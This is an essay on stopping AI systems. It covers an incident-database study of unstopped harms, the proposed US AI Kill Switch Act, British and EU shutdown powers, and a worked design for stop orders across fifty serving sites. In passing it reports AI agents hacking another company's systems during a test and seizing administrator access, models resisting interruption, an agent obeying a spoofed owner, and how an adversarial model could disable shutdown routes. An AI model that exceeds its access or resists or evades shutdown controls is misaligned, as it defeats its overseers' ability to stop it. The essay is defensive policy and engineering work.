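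Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the formula explains why a crew should pause a session on weak evidence and stop the model only on stronger evidence. It also suggests that OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. Pausing an internal test would have done little harm, so even a small chance that the agents were out of control was reason enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so they too misjudged how well they had contained their tests.

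A nuclear launch also depends on uncertain evidence. Allen and Levin recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected a "high reliability" satellite warning of an American attack. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds rather than rocket flares. The difference is who judges that evidence. Under Minuteman, the president makes the judgement and the crews authenticate the order. An AI company could likewise have senior staff decide and crews check signatures, but the crews would then contribute no judgement, and a stop would have to wait for the senior staff. It would be better for the crews to judge whether to impose a short hold, and for senior staff to join them if the hold needs to last.

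People may not follow even a clear rule. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

### Incidents that nobody stopped

Perez's study of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version, Perez used 80 to develop the method and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez set rules in advance for resolving disagreements and decided some of the difficult cases personally. Perez then excluded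 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

The 80 per cent of incidents without a stop total 972. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.

In 340 of the 972 cases, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but people lacked either the legal authority or the technical means. Perez divided these cases by which of the two was missing.

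| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92 per cent |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90 per cent |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83 per cent |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20 per cent |

In 30 of the 35 cases where a system acted with little supervision, the missing element was technical. That seems to support spending money on better ways to stop AI agents, but the sample provides little evidence about agents in data centres. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

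The 80 per cent figure also doesn't mean that 80 per cent of attempts to stop an AI system fail. Many of the harms were over before anyone could react. In a fatal crash in 2016, for example, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. The database also includes only problems that someone reported, so it probably omits many cases in which people quietly stopped a system in time.

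The legal and technical shares are even less certain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and found that five needed correcting. One of the study's rules also treats harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If the main gap were instead the lack of a reliable filter, all 249 could count as technical, and the overall legal share would fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent.

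The finding that most harmful systems kept running is more reliable. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically and Perez did not correct, 83 per cent involved no stop. More autonomous systems were stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for the least autonomous, though Perez warns that the models were less consistent in judging autonomy.

### A system that can react to its controls

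A missile does not respond to the people trying to control it, but some AI systems have acted against attempts to interrupt them. A system need not be hostile to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that continuing to run may help a system finish its task, though they add that this does not mean every capable system must resist. Such resistance seems rare so far. Perez found only two cases among the 1,213 incidents. Experiments have produced far higher rates, but often in artificial situations that the models may have recognised as tests.

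The possibility of an opponent weakens every calculation that treats failures as chance events. Five independent routes for a stop order would almost never all fail by chance, but an opponent that knows of a flaw common to all five may disable them whenever it chooses. People have already attacked safety equipment in this way. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software written to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

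Stopping a model doesn't require its cooperation. Perez points out that a model by itself only produces output, and that people can cut off the program that acts on that output, whatever it is. This works only if the model's agents can't change the controls. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to parts of its research systems, so a company should assume that its own agents could do the same on any machine they can reach. That is another reason to keep the equipment that carries out stop orders separate, with its own accounts and keys.

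Agents can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger changed a display name to match its owner's. An agent should therefore never decide whether a stop order is genuine. Separate equipment should check the order's signature and, if it is valid, stop the agent without relying on it to comply.

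## Who has the authority to order a stop

A valid signature proves who sent a stop order, but not that the sender had the authority to send it. This question hardly arises in the missile force, because only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and everyone who relays or carries out the order works for the same government. Suppliers, customers and foreign governments have no legal say in what a launch crew does.

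Only the president can order a Minuteman launch, but authority to stop an AI service is divided among several parties. The developer can usually withdraw a model at will, subject to its commitments to customers. A cloud provider's rights depend on its contract with the developer. A building's operator can cut the power in a fire, but its lease may not let it do so merely because it distrusts a tenant's software. A customer can stop its own agents, and its contract may also oblige the other companies to keep the service running. Any country that has serving sites, users or the developer's headquarters may also want a say.

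### Borrowed powers

In June 2026 the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's, in neither case under a law about AI. It stopped Anthropic's models with an export control directive. The Commerce Department has not published its legal basis, but Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains in Lawfare how this probably worked. American export rules cover intangible "technology" as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by writing to it, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need.

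Rozenshtein thinks this is at least legally plausible. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his complaint that the government has enormous power over the leading models but no coherent rules about when to use it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the directive "a new instrument of state power" that can switch off a model "at once and unilaterally". Perez records that Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

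OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in response to a request, acting under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements. An executive order the president signed a week before the Anthropic directive would not have helped in either case. According to Perez, the order recognises the risks of AI agents but doesn't name anyone who may halt a model already in use, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

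### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US Congress, 2026), a bill before the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would replace this improvisation with a procedure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order a company to slow or stop a model. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

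Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's computation, end all access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Listing computation separately from access is good drafting because ending access doesn't show that computation has stopped. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, nobody outside the company could tell whether its replicas were still loaded. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

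The bill applies only to large models and large businesses. The computing used to develop the model must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must run the model, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who provides a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. A data-centre operator that only rents out space also seems to be exempt, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone.

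Read literally, the revenue test would exclude every new model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so on that reading the Secretary would have had no authority over it before 2027. The sponsors probably mean a company's revenue from all its large models. The Secretary could clarify this when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

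The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
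- The model conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lose control of the model, which means that it pursues a goal they did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

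A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would take in more than it paid in fines. But the Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel the company to obey, and few companies would defy a judge.

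Apart from these appeals, the bill has no procedure for ending an order. The government took more than two weeks to lift its directive against Anthropic, and under the bill a stop could last that long or longer without anyone having to justify it again.

### Two incidents the bill might miss

According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill deals with the problems behind both the Anthropic directive and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill might not have applied to either case.

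Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers companies that offer a model to others, and OpenAI was not offering this one to anybody. The bill also exempts testing, though a government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached another company's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming (searching for a system's weaknesses by attacking it) as taking place in a controlled environment.

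Fable presents a different difficulty because the emergency power requires an incident that has already happened. Amazon's researchers had got around the model's safeguards, but nobody had died, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. The government feared what other people might do with it.

The concealment test has the opposite fault, because it sets no minimum harm. A model that hid one trivial step from its monitor could qualify. The order would have to be "proportionate", which limits what the Secretary could demand but not how often. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch and when they would be justified. The bill clearly gives the power to the Secretary, but its criteria could prevent the Secretary from acting before a disaster while allowing intervention over something trivial.

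### For and against the bill

The sponsors argue that the government will intervene in an emergency whatever the law provides, so it should have suitable tools and procedures ready beforehand. Lieu calls the June directive "a blunt trade instrument" and complains that officials could only do nothing or order a worldwide shutdown. Supporters also expect a commercial benefit. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares a shutdown capability to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring such a capability, though respondents could support the requirement without saying what should trigger a shutdown.

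Some critics fear that a compulsory switch would make models less secure. CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while giving the government access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit the same access. The comparison is imperfect, as CyberScoop acknowledges, because the Clipper Chip exposed people's secrets. The bill also leaves the switch with the company, which would operate it on the Secretary's order. Even so, a badly designed switch could let an intruder take down a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

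Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would prefer compulsory monitoring to a kill switch. In a television interview quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), he argued that AI systems can't yet take over computers by themselves and defy attempts to switch them off. He is wrong about the first part, since OpenAI's agents seized another company's computers in July, but OpenAI could have shut them down if it had known what they were doing. The incident supports better monitoring but doesn't make the switch unnecessary, because monitoring is of little use to people who can't act on what they find.

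Abuse is a more serious worry. A Secretary could stop a company's model for political reasons and then decide the company's request to reconsider, or refuse it by not answering for five days. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. An expiry date would help. For example, one official's order could lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it, much as a single command centre's hold should need a second centre to confirm it.

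At the start of December 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. By 19 October it had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate blocked a similar proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September. Giella notes that President Trump promised before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

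A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. If he prevails, a developer might one day have to answer to California as well as the federal government.

### A button in Europe, a last resort in Britain

The European Union's AI Act requires equipment for stopping high-risk AI systems but doesn't put anyone in command. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The supplier must build this in, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people to oversee it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.

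Article 14 gives a local supervisor control over a single use of a model. A manager could halt a program that ranks job applicants while the underlying model continued to serve everyone else. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk simply because it is powerful, so Article 14 doesn't require a way to stop the whole fleet. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That is closer to a stop order, but it suits regulators who have time to investigate.

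UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres regulated essential services. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Sobel (2026), is more direct than the American bill and would add "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, supported it. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a revised version that Lord Clement-Jones had put forward in the House of Lords by August 2026. The table compares the British proposal with the American bill.

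| | AI Kill Switch Act | British last-resort powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Who would have to obey | Large companies that offer their models to others | Data-centre operators, and companies that deploy AI on a large scale |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A compromised network, linked to AI, that poses a catastrophic risk |
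| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Before a restart | No conditions | An incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison and a fine |

The British proposal is much closer to Minuteman. Companies would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a stop order, give ministers a secure channel for sending it, and hold regular exercises to show that the system worked. Sobel's original placed these duties only on data-centre operators, who can usually stop a model only by shutting down everything around it. The Lords version added the companies that deploy AI, which can stop a model with less disruption to other systems.

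Peers pressed the government to adopt emergency powers in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The government refused, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). One obvious objection, expressed in Hale's title, is that a British switch would do nothing about dangerous systems built and run in America.

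In October the government proposed its own clause. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the milder official purpose of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down.

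Britain therefore seems to have no dedicated power to stop an AI data centre, but it may acquire a general one. Part 4 of the same bill would let ministers give national security directions to individual regulated companies. Since the bill would also regulate data centres, a minister might be able to direct an operator to disconnect a dangerous customer. The bill was still before Parliament in October, so nobody has tested that reading.

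### Seven laws out of forty

Perez examined forty laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. South Korea's law on "intelligent information services", for example, provides for an emergency shutdown. None of the forty fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. American state laws on AI mostly require reports, assessments or disclosures from companies. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

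A clear power to stop something is useless if nobody feels responsible for using it. Perez describes an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes. Each was allowed to press the marked stop button, but none did. He died ten days later. A law that lets five organisations stop an AI model could fail the same way if each assumes another is better placed to act. The law should make one organisation responsible for deciding and let the others act if that one doesn't.

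Under the American bill, the order would go to the company that runs the model, which works only if the company can still control the model. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly. If the private companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

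A court could order a reluctant data-centre operator to shut down, but the delay might be too long. Cutting the site off from the internet would mean compelling many companies, under powers that Colgan and colleagues call "ill-suited, untested, or both". The government's emergency powers over the grid have a similar weakness. The best known, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity, which is nearly the opposite of what a shutdown requires. If civilisation were threatened, officials might ignore these obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a lesser emergency, in which officials would hesitate to break the law and the people they needed might refuse to help.

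H.R. 9917 would help little in their example of a medium-sized firm running an adapted hacking model in rented space. The firm would probably earn too little to be covered, and its landlord wouldn't be covered because it doesn't offer the model to anyone. The original developer might well be covered but couldn't stop the adapted copy. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it. Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure and a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each place where someone could halt it. That proposal would reach the landlord, the only party in this example still able to act.

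### When the supplier's control is the danger

The Pentagon has argued that Anthropic has too much control over its model Claude, whereas most proposals for AI shutdown assume that a developer might have too little. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The Next Web gives this account in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

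On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because an official can punish a supplier for the wrong reason even when the supplier poses a real risk. Rozenshtein had earlier called the designation "legally dubious". In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

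Whatever the Pentagon's motives, its argument deserves a serious answer. If any one of an AI company's command centres can stop a model everywhere, a few employees could withdraw it from an army in the middle of a battle. The Air Force would never buy a missile that the manufacturer could prevent from launching, and Minuteman's designers kept even the crews' own inhibit command weak out of a similar fear.

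The government can't easily require large developers to be able to stop their models and also eliminate their influence over the models that the armed forces use. H.R. 9917 contains no exception for military use, so a large developer that obeyed it would have to keep a means of stopping those models too, and with it some of the influence that the appeals court's majority accepted as a risk.

Part of the answer is to separate the power to stop a model from the power to change it. Soldiers would notice within seconds that a model had stopped and could turn to whatever fallback they had prepared, but they might never notice an update that made it slightly worse at recognising certain targets. A military customer could therefore accept a channel that carries only stop orders and still refuse any update its own staff had not tested.

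For uses where even a brief stop could kill people, the customer could run a separate copy on its own machines and put its own officers in charge of stopping it. The developer would then send warnings instead of orders, and the officers would have to be ready to act on them at any hour. This arrangement is reasonable for a few military systems, but hospitals, banks and power companies could all make a similar case. Each exemption would leave another copy running when the model itself was the danger.

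### When two lawful authorities disagree

Suppose a model runs at fifty equal sites, eight of them in Britain. A British minister lawfully orders a stop, but the American government wants the service to continue. The eight British sites should stop, because British law gives the minister authority over machines in Britain, and the police can enforce it.

That alone would achieve little. The other 42 sites could each handle the extra traffic, about 19 per cent, if they had been running below 84 per cent of capacity, and people in London would then get answers from Dublin or Virginia. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* makes the same point about financial firms, whose systems move work elsewhere when a data centre fails. For the order to work, the developer would also have to block British users at every site, and the minister would need legal power over the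 developer as well as the buildings.

An American order would reach much further. If the developer is an American company and its staff hold the keys that sign stop orders, the US government can in practice stop the model in Britain even if the British government objects. Equipment at a site can check a signature but can't resolve a conflict between two countries' laws, so it should stop the model whenever it receives a valid order, and the governments can continue their dispute while the model is off.

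The people in a command centre need to check that a government's demand is real. They should telephone the ministry on a number exchanged in advance and know which officials may issue which orders. If the demand is genuine and appears lawful, they should obey it first and let the lawyers challenge it afterwards. If it is plainly outside the official's powers, they should refuse it.

Each stop order should record which authority requested it and where it applies. If the British and American governments have both ordered a stop and the American government withdraws its order, the British sites must stay off until the British government agrees to a restart or a court overrules it. A site should never destroy anything in response to a stop order. One government may want the weights deleted while another requires the company to preserve them, as under H.R. 9917. The site can keep an encrypted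 copy that nobody can run while a court decides, but it can't reverse a deletion.

An order to keep a model running should never automatically cancel a stop. Suppose an Irish court tells the developer to restore service to Dublin's hospitals while an American stop is in force. The developer's staff can't sign a restart without breaking American law, so the site stays off. The court can fine the company but can't sign the restart itself. If Ireland finds that unacceptable, it has to arrange in advance for a separate copy of the model, with keys held in Ireland, and accept that nobody in Washington can switch that copy off.

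## A worked design for fifty sites, and how to test it

Suppose a company runs a model at fifty serving sites in several clouds. Nobody has built the shutdown system described here, but working through its design shows how the rules for votes, holds and leases behave together. Five staffed command centres, A to E, each have primary charge of ten sites, with A watching sites 1 to 10, B watching 11 to 20, and so on. Each centre's crew handles routine faults at its own sites and investigates if one goes silent. As in a Minuteman squadron, any centre can send orders to all fifty sites.

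Any one of the five centres can impose a hold, which pauses the model. A second centre can confirm the hold, which removes its time limit, and any three can lift a hold immediately, whether or not it has been confirmed. If two centres object to a hold and nobody confirms it, it ends after thirty minutes. Each model at each site also needs a 15-minute lease, which three centres renew every five minutes. At each site, a small separate computer called the receiver checks orders and leases and can switch off the machines that run the model.

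### The contents of a stop order

A stop order in this design is 96 bytes long. The example is a hold that centre B sends to every site.

| Field | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type of message | 1 | Version 1, hold |
| Issuing centre | 1 | B |
| Sequence number | 4 | 212, the next in B's own series |
| Target | 8 | The model's entry in the company's register, including every version derived from it |
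| Scope | 7 | One bit for each site, with all fifty switched on |
| Level | 1 | Pause |
| Requesting authority | 2 | The company itself |
| Time signed | 4 | 14:06 |
| Expiry | 4 | 14:06 the next day |
| Signature | 64 | Centre B's, which two people on duty must approve |

To confirm the hold, object to it or vote to lift it, a centre sends a message of the same length, with B's order number as the target. No message needs two centres' signatures, so no centre has to wait for another before sending.

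*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses similar fields to withdraw an AI agent's permission to use a tool. Each message names the permission, a sequence number, the effective time and the issuer. The gateways that control access to the tools reject any message that would return them to an earlier state. The receivers in the fifty-site design should be less strict, because stop orders add up instead of replacing one another. If B's order 213 arrives before order 212, both should count. Each receiver therefore keeps a list of the orders it has carried out and ignores only repeats.

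The expiry time limits how long a site may accept a new order. It never lifts a stop already in force. Twenty-four hours gives an order time to get through after a network fault, but keeps a stray copy from shutting down the service months later. An attacker who moved a site's clock forward could make it reject every order as expired, so the receiver should take the time from its signed lease renewals.

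The level can be throttle, pause, gentle stop or immediate stop. The last three resemble the stop categories in an international machinery standard that Perez cites. Category 0 (like an immediate stop) cuts the power at once, category 1 (like a gentle stop) brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 (like a pause) halts the machine but leaves the power on.

### What a site sends back

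When an order arrives, the receiver checks the signature and passes a copy of the order to the other sites it can reach. It then changes the control plane's target so that nothing restarts the replicas, and pauses or ends them. It sends a confirmation only after checking the result.

Software often reports that a task has stopped when it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested a program that runs an AI agent by interrupting it during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the program reported at once that it had "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took full effect.

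Liu and colleagues produced the same kind of error across a network. They stored an agent's permission at eight gateways and sent a signed withdrawal to two relays, each responsible for four gateways. They had blocked one relay's connection to its gateways. Both relays saved and acknowledged the message, but 112 of the agent's 225 attempted actions still went through. The researchers ran the test 30 times on each of two separate sets of machines, with the same result every time. The proportion reflects the test's design, because they had assigned 112 of the actions to the blocked gateways. More importantly, the sender received the same acknowledgements whether or not the withdrawal had worked.

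Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish six stages: the issuer records the order, queues it, gets an acknowledgement, learns that the relay has saved it, learns that every gateway is enforcing it, and sees that no forbidden action has followed. They prove that the first four stages alone cannot establish the sixth. The receivers in the fifty-site design should confirm only at the sixth stage, using evidence from outside the control plane. A busy AI chip draws several times as much power as an idle one, so a power meter can reveal replicas that the control plane has missed. The signed confirmation would give the order number, the level reached, the number of replicas still loaded, and the meter reading.

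Each centre's screen should show a site as stopped, running or unknown. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use three similar results and never change "unknown" to a success because of a timeout. In one of their examples, a controller cancels an agent's task, revokes its credentials and sees its program exit, but a message the agent sent earlier is still in another company's queue and can take effect. In their tests, cancellation alone did not stop such late actions, but the actions failed once the service that would have carried them out also had instructions to refuse them. A confirmation from all fifty sites therefore shows that the model has stopped, but actions its agents have already started elsewhere may still take effect.

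The confirmation also depends on an honest site operator. Ansari lists the risk that a cloud provider that wanted to keep the model running could lie about which model it was serving.

### A valid stop

At two in the afternoon, centre B's monitoring shows the model's agents breaking into another company's computers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The alert reaches B's crew |
| 14:06 | B orders a hold at all fifty sites |
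| 14:07 | Forty-eight sites confirm that they have paused the model. Site 37 reports two replicas still running, and site 12 sends nothing |
| 14:08 | D's crew, in charge of site 37, tells its receiver to cut the power to those two replicas |
| 14:10 | Site 37 confirms |
| 14:15 | D's crew, having read the original logs, confirms the hold and raises it to a full stop |
| 14:18 | Forty-nine sites confirm that they have ended every replica |
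| 14:20 | Site 12's lease runs out |
| 14:50 | A technician at site 12 finds the model stopped and a broken network card in the receiver |

A researcher had started the two replicas at site 37 by hand, so the control plane had no record of them. Cutting the mains did not stop them immediately. In the server racks described in Meta (2021), batteries keep the servers running for another 90 seconds so that programs can save their data.

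Site 12 could have run the model for up to 14 minutes after the order. Its lease was last renewed at 14:05, and the centres automatically refuse to renew the lease of any site that has not confirmed a hold. The screens still show the site as unknown after the lease expires at 14:20, because a fault that stopped the receiver from responding might also have stopped it from enforcing the lease.

The weakest assumption is that the register lists every copy of the model. OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint in July 2026 when it shut down a family of models. If this company made the same mistake, all fifty sites could confirm the stop while the overlooked checkpoint kept running.

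### The loss of one centre

At 02:00 a flood cuts the power to centre C, which is responsible for sites 21 to 30. The other centres do not receive its regular signal at 02:01. By 02:03 the crew at centre D has taken over the ten sites, following a list the centres agreed in advance. No site stops, because the other four centres can still renew the leases.

The flood hardly affects the company's ability to stop the model, but it makes an accidental outage more likely. If each remaining centre has an independent one-in-ten chance of being out of action, the chance that all four are out at once is one in 10,000, so at least one can almost always order a hold. But the chance that fewer than three are working when a renewal is due rises from 0.9 per cent to about 5 per cent. The company could reduce this risk by requiring two renewals instead of three, but then both halves of a split network could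 keep the model running. Opening a reserve post for C's crew within a few hours would be better.

The returning crew should not vote until it has a list of the orders currently in force, or it might help restart a model without knowing why the others stopped it. The other centres should leave C's signing key valid unless they suspect an intruder, because C may still be able to reach some sites by another route and see something they can't.

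The weakest assumption is that the other four centres don't share C's problem. That is reasonable if C failed because of a flood, but much less so if it failed after a software update that all five installed.

### A network split

At 09:02 a fault cuts off centres A and B and twenty sites on one continent from the other three centres and thirty sites. All the sites renewed their leases at 09:00, so they keep running at first.

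At 09:07 A's crew sees evidence that the model is dangerous and orders a hold. The twenty reachable sites pause the model by 09:08, and B confirms the hold at 09:13. The order doesn't reach the other thirty sites, and C, D and E keep renewing their leases. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can get information to a site while it is unreachable.

At 09:15 the leases on all the other models at the twenty isolated sites run out, because A and B can supply only two of the three renewals. Every user on that side of the split now loses every model, including the ones nobody suspects. That is a large outage for a cable fault to cause, and a reason to give less capable models longer leases.

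Engineers repair the link at 09:40. The orders from A and B are still valid and spread to the other thirty sites, which pause the suspect model by 09:41. The other models can restart without a vote once their sites obtain three renewals, though they should restart in stages. Restarting the suspect model requires three votes.

The thirty sites ran the model for 33 minutes after the others paused it. The design therefore assumes that the agents do nothing irreversible in that time, which is the weakest assumption in any of the four scenarios.

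### A mistaken stop

The company also serves a model that hospitals use to summarise records and sort incoming patients. At 03:10 E's crew mistakes an exercise by the company's security team for an attack and orders a hold on that model everywhere. All fifty sites have paused it by 03:11, and the first hospital calls at 03:14.

A's crew finds the exercise in the company calendar at 03:19 and votes to lift the hold. C's crew does the same at 03:23 and D's at 03:28. The third vote ends the hold immediately; with only two, it would have lasted until 03:40. The replicas are still in memory, so the hospitals' requests resume at 03:29, 19 minutes after the order, and other users return over the next ten minutes.

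If B had made a second mistake and raised the hold to a full stop at 03:15, the harm would have been much greater, because the sites would have ended their replicas and might have taken hours to return to service. A centre that agrees with a hold should therefore normally confirm it as a pause, and end the replicas only if leaving them in memory is itself dangerous.

The scenario assumes that the hospitals' fallback works at three in the morning with few staff on duty. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how frustrated security and technology companies were when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended that June. Those companies are probably better prepared to lose software suddenly than night nurses are.

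| Scenario | What stops | When | Who can reverse it | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid stop | The model at all fifty sites | At 48 sites within a minute of the order; at the last by 14 minutes | Any three centres | The register lists every copy |
| Lost centre | Nothing | Not applicable | C's crew resumes its duties once it is up to date | The other centres don't share the fault |
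| Network split | The suspect model everywhere; all other models at twenty sites | The suspect model after 1 minute at twenty sites and 34 at thirty; the others 13 minutes after the fault | Three centres for the suspect model; renewed leases for the others | The agents do nothing irreversible before the repair |
| Mistaken stop | The hospitals' model at all fifty sites | Within a minute, for 19 minutes | Any three centres at once, or two after thirty minutes | The hospitals' fallback works at night |

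### Launching without a launch

A company can't tell from the design alone whether its sites would behave like this. The Air Force has the same problem with Minuteman, so it rehearses almost everything except the launch. Twice a year it holds a Simulated Electronic Launch-Minuteman test, or SELM, on missiles in their working silos. The 91st Missile Wing at Minot held one on 3 June 2026 with an independent test group from California (Davies, 2026, *91st Missile Wing successfully conducts SELM test*).

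Schochenmaier and Lebens describe an earlier test at the base in *Team Minot validates deterrent capability*. The Air Force took two control centres and six missiles off alert, and maintenance teams physically disconnected them from the rest of the squadron. Crews replaced the centres' normal control panels with test panels. They could then send real commands through this "mini-squadron" without the commands reaching a working missile. The maintenance alone took more than 1,500 hours of labour.

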